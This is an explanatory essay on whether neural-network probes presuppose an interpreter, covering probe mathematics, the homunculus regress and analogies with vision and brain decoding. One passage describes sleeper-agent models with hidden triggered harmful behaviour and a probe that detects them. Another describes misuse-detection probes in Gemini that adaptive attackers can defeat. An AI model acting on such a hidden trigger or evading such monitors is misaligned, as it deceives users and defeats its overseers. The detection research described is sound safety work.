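# Do Interpretability Probes Presuppose an Interpreter?

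## What does a probe do, and what could "interpreter" mean?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal state, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a sentence, or whether a user's request is part of a cyberattack. Probes belong to interpretability, the field of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. When a probe succeeds, researchers commonly say that the network has a "representation" of the property. That description raises an old problem from the philosophy of mind. A map represents a coastline to someone who can read maps, but it is not obvious who or what reads the numbers inside a network.

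### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, applies arithmetic with settings learned in training, and outputs a new list, called an activation. A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, so a 100-token prompt produces about ten million numbers.

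Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer as a set of components that share one channel, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which transforms each token's activation separately. The layer adds their results to what was already there:

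new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

An activation halfway through the network is a running total of what the earlier layers have contributed. Engineers don't decide what each number in it should stand for. Single numbers often respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, which is one reason researchers look for patterns across the whole list of numbers.

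### How researchers train a linear probe

A probing study involves two models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. A researcher records the network's activations and trains a second, much smaller model to predict each word's part of speech from them. The original network stays fixed, and it was not trained to identify parts of speech.

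The work starts with a property and a set of labelled inputs. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) the property is grammaticality, and each sentence has a label of 0 or 1. The researchers run every sentence through a language model and record the activation at the last token, usually a punctuation mark. They then search for a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation h, and a single offset b, such that

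p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the activations with label 1 and near 0 for the rest. The expression w·h is a weighted sum: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any score z into the range between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. A probe of this kind is a linear probe, because it combines the numbers in the activation only by a weighted sum.

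Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, h = (2, −1), and that the fitting has produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is

1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5

and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. A different activation, (0, 1), gets a score of −0.5 and a probability of about 0.38. All the activations with a score of exactly zero lie on a straight line, and the probe sorts activations by the side of the line on which they fall. With 3,584 numbers the line becomes a flat boundary in a space of 3,584 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

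Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is larger when the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. If the label of (2, −1) is 1, the penalty is −ln(0.82), or 0.20. If the label is 0, the penalty is −ln(0.18), or about 1.70. A standard fitting procedure starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adds a small multiple of (label − p) × h to w, which raises the score where it was too low and lowers it where it was too high. Researchers usually penalize large weights too, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents of the training examples.

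The last step is to test the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. *Confidence Without Cause* uses 135 groups of prompts, each labeled sensitive or stable according to how the model's answers behave. It trains a probe on 134 groups, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every group has been held out once. The best result, at layer 18, is 0.760. A classifier given the words of the prompts but no activations reaches 0.651, so a good part of what the probe can predict is predictable from the wording. The gap between the two figures is a fairer measure of what the activations contribute than the 0.760 alone.

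### Where the word comes from

The output in the worked example was 0.82, but the formula doesn't specify what that number means. If the training labels marked sentences as true or false, a researcher will read it as "probably true". If they marked parts of speech, the same number could mean "probably a noun". *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to catch faulty requests from a language model to outside software, labels correct requests 0 and incorrect ones 1. Swapping those labels would reverse the signs of the probe's weights and turn an output of 0.82 into 0.18, without changing the language model.

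The labels also limit what a probe can output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probing yields a concept such as "cat", not a whole claim such as "the cat sat on the mat". Researchers can train a probe for a whole claim, but in the standard method they need a separate probe for each one, so they must think of the claim beforehand.

Researchers can even take labels from one setting and reinterpret them in another. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector without using examples of that behaviour. They took the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded activations for the answers yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other.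 The resulting direction separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC over 99%, which means that the detector had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random triggered prompt above a random normal one. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of prompt produce such different activations that many directions would tell them apart. If so, the high AUROC doesn't show that this direction means "I am about to do something dangerous".

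Researchers choose a probe's labels, but the model's activations determine which labels a weighted sum can match. A well-known example involves a small language model trained on game records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues first tried to read the board from the model's activations with the labels "black" and "white". Their linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. With the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, linear probes on the same model reached 99% at the fourth layer.

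### Origins and present uses

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks without letting them influence the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, with almost no increases along the way. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the layer that feeds it, so Alain and Bengio explained the drop by arguing that later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion beside a dump of raw computer data. The data held more information, but a person could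 recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

Language researchers had developed a similar method. Belinkov dates what may be the first probing studies to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. They were interested in grammar and meaning, and over the following years researchers found many linguistic properties that probes could recover.

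Much of the recent work is about monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports lessons that informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in its Gemini models to detect misuse. Its experiments concern requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one arrangement, requests with low scores pass, those with high scores are treated as attacks, and a language model examines only those in between. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the error rate was lower than for the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and the paper's techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

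Other probes estimate whether a model's answer will be correct. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which a probe reads a model's activations at several points while the model is still writing out the solution to a mathematics problem, and predicts whether the finished solution will be correct. For such purposes, the probe's score only needs to correlate with the property of interest. Barez and colleagues count detection and early triage among the proper uses of probes, but warn against concluding from a probe's accuracy that the network uses the property.

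### Content and its carrier

Suppose the pair of numbers (2, −1), stored as a physical pattern in a computer's memory, represents a certain sentence as true. The pattern is the carrier, which philosophers call the vehicle, and its content is that the sentence is true. In the 2024 essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares the carrier to the lines on a map and the content to the territory. Someone could measure the lines precisely without knowing which country they show.

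Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. Williams found both uses in an influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, where features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes parts of a dog, such as its head. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue that this confusion hides two lines of research, one into which neurons or directions carry content and the other into what the content is. Neither settles what makes a given pattern represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

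An experiment on two language models shows how a carrier can transfer without its content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting activation patterns from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Phi-3's output shifted measurably towards material related to the original input, more than it did in a control condition. But when Phi-3 generated text freely, the text diverged from the subject of the original input. The paper therefore claims that the carrier transferred and makes no claim about the content. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and it treats the generated text as the sign of what the content was, an assumption that does not hold on every theory of content.

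A probe's accuracy primarily measures how closely the carrier, the pattern being probed, varies with the labels. Philosophers describe this kind of relation by saying that one thing carries information about another. Smoke carries information about fire, in the stock example that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Some theories explain representation in terms of such information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) notes that engineers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding that helps a model do its work, whereas many philosophers reserve the word for states that also play the right role in the system that has them. A highly accurate probe can therefore meet the engineers' standard without showing whether the state plays that role.

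### Four things that "interpreter" could mean

The claim that probes presuppose an interpreter means different things depending on what the interpreter is, and there are at least four candidates.

The most visible interpreter is the researcher, who chose the labels and reads 0.82 as "probably true". In the Gemini arrangement, software does this job instead. It compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result without anyone having to look at the score, though people chose the threshold and its purpose. A person or program in this role is an outside interpreter. Would a probe's output be about anything if no outside interpreter gave it a meaning?

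The interpreter may be the decoder itself. A decoder is any procedure that maps activations to a label, a value or words, and a linear probe is one of the simplest. The blogger Sean Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German and finds the pattern of a German verb in the brain of a person who doesn't. A sufficiently powerful decoder could likewise supply knowledge that the model lacks, which is why researchers keep their probes weak. When a decoder outputs a word, we have to ask how much of the content was already in the activation and how much the decoder added.

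Activations also have readers inside the network, though only in a thin sense. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, stress that parts of a transformer take in activations through weighted sums, just as a linear probe does. For instance, at the end of the network, the model multiplies the final activation by one list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the sums determine which token is likely to come next. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example, but here the result changes what the network does. Such a part is a consumer, meaning a later part of the same system whose operation depends on the state. A consumer need not understand anything, just as a thermostat's switch responds to heat without understanding it.

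Consumers and probes can differ in what they can decode. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on a modular arithmetic task, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual weighted sums. In runs where the network had not learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, the output stage was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. Some philosophers hold that consumers help determine content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's 1978 remark that the content of an information-bearing state must be "a function of its function in the system". Harding's criterion, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), likewise requires that the system use the information to perform a task. Does an activation need a consumer to have content, or is it enough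 that someone can decode it?

The remaining candidate is a homunculus, a supposed inner agent that understands representations as a whole person would. No interpretability researcher sets out to find one, but ordinary descriptions of a network may assume one without saying so. For example, saying that the network "looks at" its representation of the board and "sees" that a corner is free seems to imply a small observer who does the looking. Does talk of representations inside a network depend on such an observer, and if it does, what interprets the representations inside the observer?

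## Why might a representation need an interpreter, and when does that lead to a regress?

An observer inside a network would have to understand what it observed. If that understanding consisted of further representations, those would need an observer too, and so on. Philosophers call such an endless chain a regress. Some have concluded from it that nobody can explain the mind in terms of internal representations.

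### The regress argument

Dennett (1981) sets out the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology", an essay in *Brainstorms*, that a representation represents something only to a user, who must be able to comprehend it and have beliefs and goals for it to serve. Psychologists explain what people do by supposing that they have representations in their heads, such as images, maps or sentences. An inner user of these representations would be a homunculus, so a psychologist who explains understanding in this way has assumed something that already understands.

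The argument rests on two premises:

- The interpreter premise: a state has content only if something interprets it.
- The understanding premise: whatever interprets a state must have contentful states of its own.

Suppose that a state s₁ in a network has the content that a certain sentence is true. According to the interpreter premise, some interpreter i₁ interprets s₁. According to the understanding premise, i₁ has a contentful state s₂, perhaps the belief that s₁ stands for truth. But s₂ has content only if some i₂ interprets it, and i₂ needs a contentful state s₃, so the chain can never end.

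This regress is a problem because each state depends on the next one for its content. An endless series without that kind of dependence, such as the whole numbers, is harmless. The regress is like a line of people with empty pockets, each of whom can lend ten pounds only after borrowing it from the next person. However long the line is, nobody in it ever has ten pounds. The same is true if the line forms a circle, as when i₁ and i₂ interpret each other's states. A real network also has only finitely many parts that could serve as interpreters. So if people have contentful thoughts at all, at least one of the premises is probably false.

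The premise that a representation needs an interpreter causes no regress if we apply it only to maps. A map needs a reader, and the reader has thoughts. The regress starts if we also apply the premise to those thoughts, because they would then need an interpreter too.

### Earlier versions

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce included a version of the interpreter premise in his theory of signs. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes his definition of a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". A sign stands for an object and produces an effect on the person who encounters it, which Peirce called the interpretant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, a molehill on a lawn is the sign, the mole is the object, and the interpretant is roughly the gardener's understanding that the molehill indicates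 the mole.

In his early work, from 1867 and 1868, Peirce held that the interpretant is itself a further sign of the same object. It therefore needs an interpretant too, so there can't be a last sign. A last sign would have no interpretant and so would not be a sign. The sign before it would then have no proper interpretant, so it would not be a sign either, and the same would follow for every earlier sign in the chain. Peirce accepted the infinite chain, which suited his view that every thought develops out of earlier thoughts, with no first intuition.

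By 1903 Peirce no longer claimed that an infinite series of signs comes before every sign, and in his last years he described chains of signs as tending towards an end. He described the "final interpretant" as what the sign would lead any mind to do in given circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars disagree about whether he ever gave up the infinite chain completely. His theory supports the idea of a homunculus less than it first appears to, because an interpretant is an effect and not an agent. If the effect is a readiness to act, it is also unclear why anyone would have to interpret it.

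Dennett calls the regress "Hume's Problem", after David Hume, although Hume never stated it. Hume thought that the mind contains impressions and ideas, and he refused to add an inner self to manage them. He proposed instead that each idea brings on the next by association. Dennett thinks that this scheme could not have worked, but that Hume had identified the task of getting representations to do their job with nobody there to understand them.

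Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so on that view doing it intelligently would require an earlier consultation. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, thinking that the rule requires this. A teacher can explain the rule, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. In section 201, Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp when they follow or break the rule. This amounts to rejecting the interpreter premise for rules.

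Anthony Kenny's "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971) criticizes psychologists and computer experts for a related mistake, applying words normally used for whole human beings, such as "sees", to brains or electrical systems. Someone can make this mistake without starting a regress.

### Content without an interpreter

The most direct way to avoid the regress is to deny that a representation needs an interpreter and hold that causal relations determine its content. Many older thermostats contain a strip made of two metals, one of which expands more than the other when heated, so the strip curls as the room warms and uncurls as it cools. When it uncurls far enough, it closes a switch that starts the boiler. The strip's shape varies with the temperature whether or not anyone is looking at it, and on a simple causal theory, this is enough for the shape to represent the temperature.

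A drawback of causal theories is that they make content extremely common. A scientist can learn a tree's age from its rings because they vary with its age. But Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, deny that the information is encoded in the trunk merely because someone can derive it from there. Activations in a neural network also vary with many things, including some that nobody would call their content. Philosophers who favour causal theories therefore usually add a condition, for instance about the state's function in the system.

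### Use without understanding

Someone who thinks that content requires a user can instead deny the understanding premise. The thermostat's switch responds to the shape of the strip, and the boiler responds to the switch. The switch uses the strip's state without having any beliefs about temperature. Nothing in a tree responds to the number of its rings in this way, so this approach can treat the strip as a representation without treating the rings as one.

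A defender of the regress could answer that responding to a state is not the same as interpreting it. That is a fair point about the word "interpret", but it leaves little support for the premise that a representation needs an interpreter. The premise seems obvious for maps and paintings, which people make for other people to look at, but it doesn't follow that every state with content needs a user who understands it.

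Something still has to do the work that an understanding reader would have done. Dennett describes a trade-off in which the more a representation has already been processed, the simpler its user can be. The raw pattern of light on the retina would need a very sophisticated user. The same trade-off fits Alain and Bengio's linear probes, which did better the closer they were to the network's output, where earlier layers had already done more of the processing.

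### Dividing the interpreter into simpler parts

Dennett's proposal is meant to bridge the gap between a thermostat, which understands nothing, and a person, who does understand things. A programmer who wants a computer to play chess can begin with a flow chart in which each box has a job, without specifying how the box does it. Dennett compares the chart to a committee of homunculi. The programmer then replaces each box with a flow chart of simpler boxes, and repeats this until each box only has to remember whether to answer yes or no. A machine can do that, so there is no homunculus left to explain. In Dennett's view, homunculi are a problem only if they have all of the ability the theorist set out to explain.

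A computer can add 6 and 6 using simple circuits called logic gates, none of which does anything that resembles knowing what 12 is. In binary, 6 is 110 and 12 is 1100. The computer works through the columns from right to left, and for each column it produces one digit to write down and one to carry. One gate supplies the digit to write down by giving a high output voltage when exactly one of its two inputs is high. Another supplies the carry by giving a high output only when both inputs are high. In the second column, where both digits are 1, the computer therefore writes 0 and carries 1. A few more gates deal with digits carried from the previous column.

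This strategy depends on denying the understanding premise, at least for the parts at the bottom, but it also explains how such parts might make up a system that does understand. Dennett claims only that artificial intelligence had solved simple cases of Hume's Problem, and he doesn't think its solution must be the only one. He also warns against being too impressed by what programs print. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved imaginary blocks around, answered a question about its reasons with "Because you asked me to". Winograd had stored the whole sentence in advance, so much of the apparent understanding came from the person reading it.

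Dennett leaves open whether a computer's data structures are real representations. If a critic objects that they are too unlike maps or human statements to count, Dennett replies that psychology may not need real representations either, since "pseudo-representations" could serve the same purpose. That would undercut the regress argument's starting premise that psychology needs real representations.

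Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, questions the requirement that the parts be progressively less intelligent. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of the atoms inside them, yet nobody thinks this makes an explanation of rotation circular. Her psychological example is a mathematical model of how a system learns to predict what comes next, which Sutton and Barto proposed in 1981. They based it on data about animal learning but suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons, and in 2001 Suri and Schultz used it to simulate activity patterns in real neurons. Figdor concludes that a part can have the same capacity as the whole without making the explanation worthless.

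Her examples show that repetition differs from regress. A rotating nucleus doesn't need another rotating thing inside it to rotate. An interpreter inside an interpreter leads to a regress only if the outer one gets its ability to interpret from the inner one, and the inner one from another further in. Dennett's simpler parts guarantee that this dependence ends, but other things may end it too.

### Does computation need an observer?

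Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, objects that Dennett's decomposition never gets rid of the last homunculus. At the bottom there are supposed to be parts that handle zeros and ones. But a physicist who examined a gate would find only voltages, and somebody has to decide which voltage counts as 1. This decision affects what the gate computes. The gate that produced the carry behaves as follows:

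| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading with high = 1 | Reading with high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The same gate computes AND on the first reading, since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the other reading it computes OR, since its output is 1 if at least one input is 1.

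People have described computers made of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats pulling on leashes to get at mice. Searle thinks this shows that computation is not a physical feature like mass. He suggests that on the textbook definition the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He grants that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states, would probably rule out the wall. But he thinks a state would still count as a 0 or a 1 only relative to someone who treats it as one. If so, the simplest homunculi have no symbols to work on unless another homunculus outside the system treats its states as symbols.

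*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* examines several of these arguments, including those about arbitrary assignment and the homunculus, and concludes that they need not trouble a realist about computation. The table above suggests one way to resist them. The first two columns stay the same whichever reading we choose. The output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, and this affects the next gate whatever anyone calls the voltages. Searle himself says that thermostats and carburettors differ from computers because we define them by their physical effects. The decomposition can end with parts defined this way instead of with zeros and ones.

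Searle could reply that this leaves only physics, and that a pattern of voltages has no content. He may be right, but that disagreement is about whether causes and functions can determine content, and it involves no regress. He also says that the computers people buy have no homunculus problem, because the user is the homunculus. Language models run on ordinary computers, so on Searle's view their activations would have content only through the people who interpret them, and the network would need no inner interpreter.

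### Can a part of a system interpret anything?

Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, develop Kenny's complaint. They accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", ascribing to a part what makes sense only for the whole. They argue that a person, not the brain, sees, thinks and decides, just as an aeroplane flies and its engines do not. A child can show that she believes the cat is on the sofa by toddling over to look for it there, but no part of her brain can do this.

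Bennett and Hacker apply this to interpretation when they discuss patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Sperry and Gazzaniga explained the patients' strange behaviour by saying that the left hemisphere doesn't know what the right one has seen, and so comes up with its own interpretation of what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker accept that the severed connection is part of the explanation, but think that talk of a hemisphere's knowledge adds nothing to it. They also object to the idea that the brain contains maps. Neuroscientists have found that points in the visual field correspond to patterns of firing in the visual cortex. Bennett and Hacker accept that this is a mapping but deny that it is a map, because a map is something that a reader uses according to conventions.

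Dennett replies that parts of the brain have weaker versions of these abilities, much as a young child "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answer that a brain "sort of" believes things only in the way that it is "sort of" an ocean, since it has waves. Figdor rejects both positions. She sees no reason to assume that a word like "predict" changes meaning between an animal and a group of neurons if scientists can use the same mathematical model for both. *Do Brains Think?* questions the sharp line that Bennett and Hacker draw between what makes sense, which they leave to philosophers, and what is true, which they leave to scientists.

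Neural networks are a slightly different case, because a computer is not part of an animal. Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing psychological properties to computers is a mistake, but not a mereological one. They regard talk of a computer's "remembering" as a figure of speech, and compare computers to filing cabinets.

Even if Bennett and Hacker are right, their view doesn't support the regress argument. If no part of a system can interpret anything, then nobody should suppose there is an interpreter inside it, and the regress can't begin. Their view also doesn't rule out consumers. A switch can respond to a strip of metal, and a layer can respond to an activation, without seeing or believing anything. Bennett and Hacker would still deny that the activation contains information in the sense that a book does, but a causal or functional theory of content doesn't rely on that sense.

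### Applying the regress to a probe

A linear probe is a short formula and has no beliefs. If the understanding premise is correct, the probe isn't an interpreter, but the researcher who reads its output as "probably true" is. It is hard to explain how the researcher's own thoughts get their content, but the same difficulty arises for someone reading a thermometer, and it isn't a reason to distrust thermometers.

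A critic who uses the regress against a probe must assume that the researcher is claiming more than a correlation. Someone who uses a probe only to detect misuse needs no such claim. The critic must also assume that the claim is about content the activation has within the network, independent of the researcher's labels. If the content depends on those labels, the researcher can supply the interpretation from outside.

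Even then, the critic needs both premises of the original argument. If causal relations can determine what an activation represents, the activation needs no interpreter. If it does need a user, the next layer may be enough, since it can compute with the activation without interpreting it.

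## What does the comparison with human perception show?

People often describe vision as if the brain prepared a picture of the world for us to look at. This description seems to require an inner interpreter. Neuroscientists use classifiers much like linear probes to work out what people are seeing from brain scans. Both cases bear on whether a decoded state needs an interpreter, but the supposed interpreter is inside the head in the first case and outside it in the second.

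### The checker-shadow illusion

The vision scientist Edward Adelson published the checker-shadow illusion in 1995. It shows a cylinder standing on a checkerboard and casting a shadow across part of it. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. B looks much lighter than A, but the two are exactly the same shade of grey, as anyone can check by covering the rest of the board.

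The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface, its luminance, is a product:

luminance = illuminance × reflectance

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, and reflectance is the proportion the surface sends back. Suppose 100 units of light fall on A but only 40 on B, because of the shadow. If A's dark paint reflects 20% of the light and B's pale paint reflects 50%, both send 20 units to the eye. The visual system can't work out the colour of the paint from those 20 units alone, because many combinations of light and paint would produce them.

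The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT explains the illusion by the cues around each square. B is lighter than its immediate neighbours, which usually means that a square is painted a light colour. Shadows tend to have soft edges and painted patterns sharp ones, so gradual changes in light have little effect on a surface's apparent colour. Where four squares meet, their edges form an X, which usually indicates a change of paint rather than lighting. These cues lead to the correct conclusion that B is a light square. The group therefore counts the illusion as a success of the visual system, which is good at working out what objects are like even though it measures light poorly.

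*A Unified Account of Perceptual Layering and Surface Appearance* attributes part of the illusion to contrast, because B has dark neighbours and A has light ones, and part to compensation for the dim light in the shadow.

Contrast effects don't require anyone to examine the surroundings. *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* describes how Yang and Purves predicted them from statistics about natural images. Suppose a certain grey is at least as bright as 80% of patches with dark surroundings, but only 30% of patches with bright surroundings. The grey ranks higher in dark surroundings, so the theory predicts that it will look lighter there, as it does. A machine can calculate these ranks by counting and comparing.

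### A corrected picture and its viewer

A popular explanation of the illusion is that the brain adjusts the shades in the image to allow for the shadow, and we see the adjusted shades instead of the actual ones. This is a reasonable summary of the processing, but taken literally it means that the brain makes a picture and then we look at it. Whoever looks at the picture must be able to see, and if their sight works like ours, it requires another picture and another viewer, which starts the regress.

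The explanation also fits badly with what viewers see. They see the shadow as well as the squares. If the brain removed the effect of the shadow, they would see an evenly lit board. In the numerical example, the light squares would have a value of 50 everywhere and the dark squares 20.

It is also hard to say where the viewer would be, because every stage of visual processing feeds others and there is no obvious stage at which someone finally observes the data. The optic nerve passes on a compressed version of the pattern on the retina, and the signals change again by the time they reach the primary visual cortex, or V1. People sometimes claim that we never see objects, only the light that hits the retina. But if such processing means that we don't really see the checkerboard, it also means that we don't really see that light, or the activity in V1.

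In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) make a similar point about how neuroscientists divide up the brain's processing. Scientists who study one region call the processing that leads up to it encoding and the processing that follows it decoding. If they turn to a later region, they relabel the steps between the two regions from decoding to encoding, although nothing in the brain has changed.

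Some of the supposed correction may happen before the signals leave the eye. MIT News' *Study sheds light on a classic visual illusion* reports evidence that simultaneous brightness contrast, in which identical discs look different against different backgrounds, relies on an estimate of brightness made in the retina. This contrast effect is only one part of the checker-shadow illusion, but the evidence doesn't fit the idea that the eye sends the brain a raw picture to correct.

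A simpler description is that the person sees the checkerboard, and all these stages are how she sees it. This description allows perception to be incomplete or mistaken. A person can see a board without noticing every scratch, and can misjudge the shade of a patch she is looking at directly.

### Could the inner picture have a weaker shadow?

A defender of the inner picture could suppose that the brain weakens the shadow instead of removing it. For example, the picture might show the shaded squares as if 70 units of light fell on them instead of 40. The light squares in the shadow would then have a value of 35 and the dark ones 14, compared with 50 and 20 outside it. B, at 35, would be lighter than A, at 20, and the shadow would still be visible because 35 is less than 50. A single picture can therefore fit the most obvious things people report about the illusion.

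Researchers might rule it out with more detailed questions, such as how many times lighter one square looks than another. In the picture just described, a light square outside the shadow is 2.5 times as light as A and about 1.43 times as light as B, so B must be 1.75 times as light as A. If a viewer's estimates don't fit together in this way, no single picture accounts for all of them.

Even consistent estimates would show that one set of numbers summarizes the person's judgements, not that there is a viewer. Later parts of the visual system could respond to such numbers the way a thermostat's switch responds to a strip of metal.

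### Knowing that the squares match

Without an inner viewer, it is harder to explain how someone who has measured the two patches can know that they match and still see B as lighter. An inner viewer would explain this, since a viewer can look at a picture and not believe it. A simple model of the brain as a set of probabilities about the world doesn't explain it, because the model could assign a high probability to a match, to a difference, or something in between, and none of these is the same as being sure of a match while seeing a difference.

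Part of the puzzle may come from the question "Which is darker?", which can refer to the paint or to the light coming from that part of the screen. A person who says that B is the lighter paint and that the patches match in light is right both times. *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, an interactive web page, suggests that people who are asked which square is brighter sensibly judge the material. Researchers face the same ambiguity, and Blakeslee and McCourt (2015) argue in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies* that much of the confusion in their field comes from defining "lightness" too loosely. But ambiguity can't fully explain the illusion, because B still looks lighter even to people who understand that the question is about the light.

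Alternatively, the two judgements may come from different processes. One process can query the visual system, meaning that it sends a signal and responds to whatever comes back. When the query is about A and B, the signal that comes back indicates a difference. The person can also measure both patches, get two equal numbers, and remember the result. Measuring doesn't rely on a visual comparison of the patches, so it can give a different answer, and learning that answer needn't change how the visual system responds to the next query. One speculative reason is that the relevant connections become fixed early in life.

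The first process only has to send one signal and respond to another, much as the boxes in Dennett's flow charts do. Calling these signals a "query" and an "answer" could bring back the homunculus if the words implied that the process understands the query. This exchange of signals would be enough to explain how one person comes to make both reports, but it doesn't explain why looking at the squares involves any experience at all.

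### Reading the brain from outside

A neuroscientist who decodes brain scans is in much the same position as an interpretability researcher with a probe. Both study a system from the outside, choose labels for its internal states, and train a classifier to predict the labels.

Much of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and produces one number for each. In a simple experiment, volunteers look at patterns of parallel stripes, called gratings, in one of two orientations. The scientist treats the voxels in a region such as V1 as a list of numbers, then trains and tests a linear classifier on these lists in the same way as a probe.

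In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if scientists can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein quote several leading researchers who seem to rely on the dictum, and argue that it is false.

Their reconstruction of the case for it runs roughly as follows:

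- Successful decoding shows that the patterns carry information about the stimulus.
- If the brain represents something in a code, it must be possible to decode it.
- A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
- Neurons combine their inputs in something like a weighted sum, so a linear classifier is a fair substitute for the brain's own decoding.

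Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Researchers already distrust powerful nonlinear classifiers because these can find information that the brain cannot use. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" too, although they seem safer. A linear classifier uses any difference between the patterns that improves its score, whether or not the brain responds to it.

An example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas shows how the classifier's method can differ from the brain's. Suppose that voxel 1 contains a signal about the stimulus plus some noise, and voxel 2 contains only the same noise. The classifier can subtract voxel 2 from voxel 1 and recover the signal exactly:

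(signal + noise) − noise = signal

Voxel 2 gets a large negative weight although it carries no information about the stimulus by itself. Perhaps no neuron performs this subtraction.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas still think that linear decoding provides a clue to the format of the information. If a weighted sum can recover the information, a single neuron that received enough of the pattern could too, though this leaves open whether any neuron does. The inference also depends on the classifier's information coming from the neurons' code and not from some accident of how the scanner measured them.

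### Orientation and motion in the visual cortex

Orientation is a useful test of the dictum because neuroscientists have good independent evidence that V1 represents it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on how V1 neurons respond to lines at different angles. In one experiment, monkeys reported an orientation by moving their eyes. The activity of single V1 neurons predicted the monkeys' reports better than chance, even on trials where the image contained no oriented signal. This suggests that random variations in V1 affected what the monkeys perceived.

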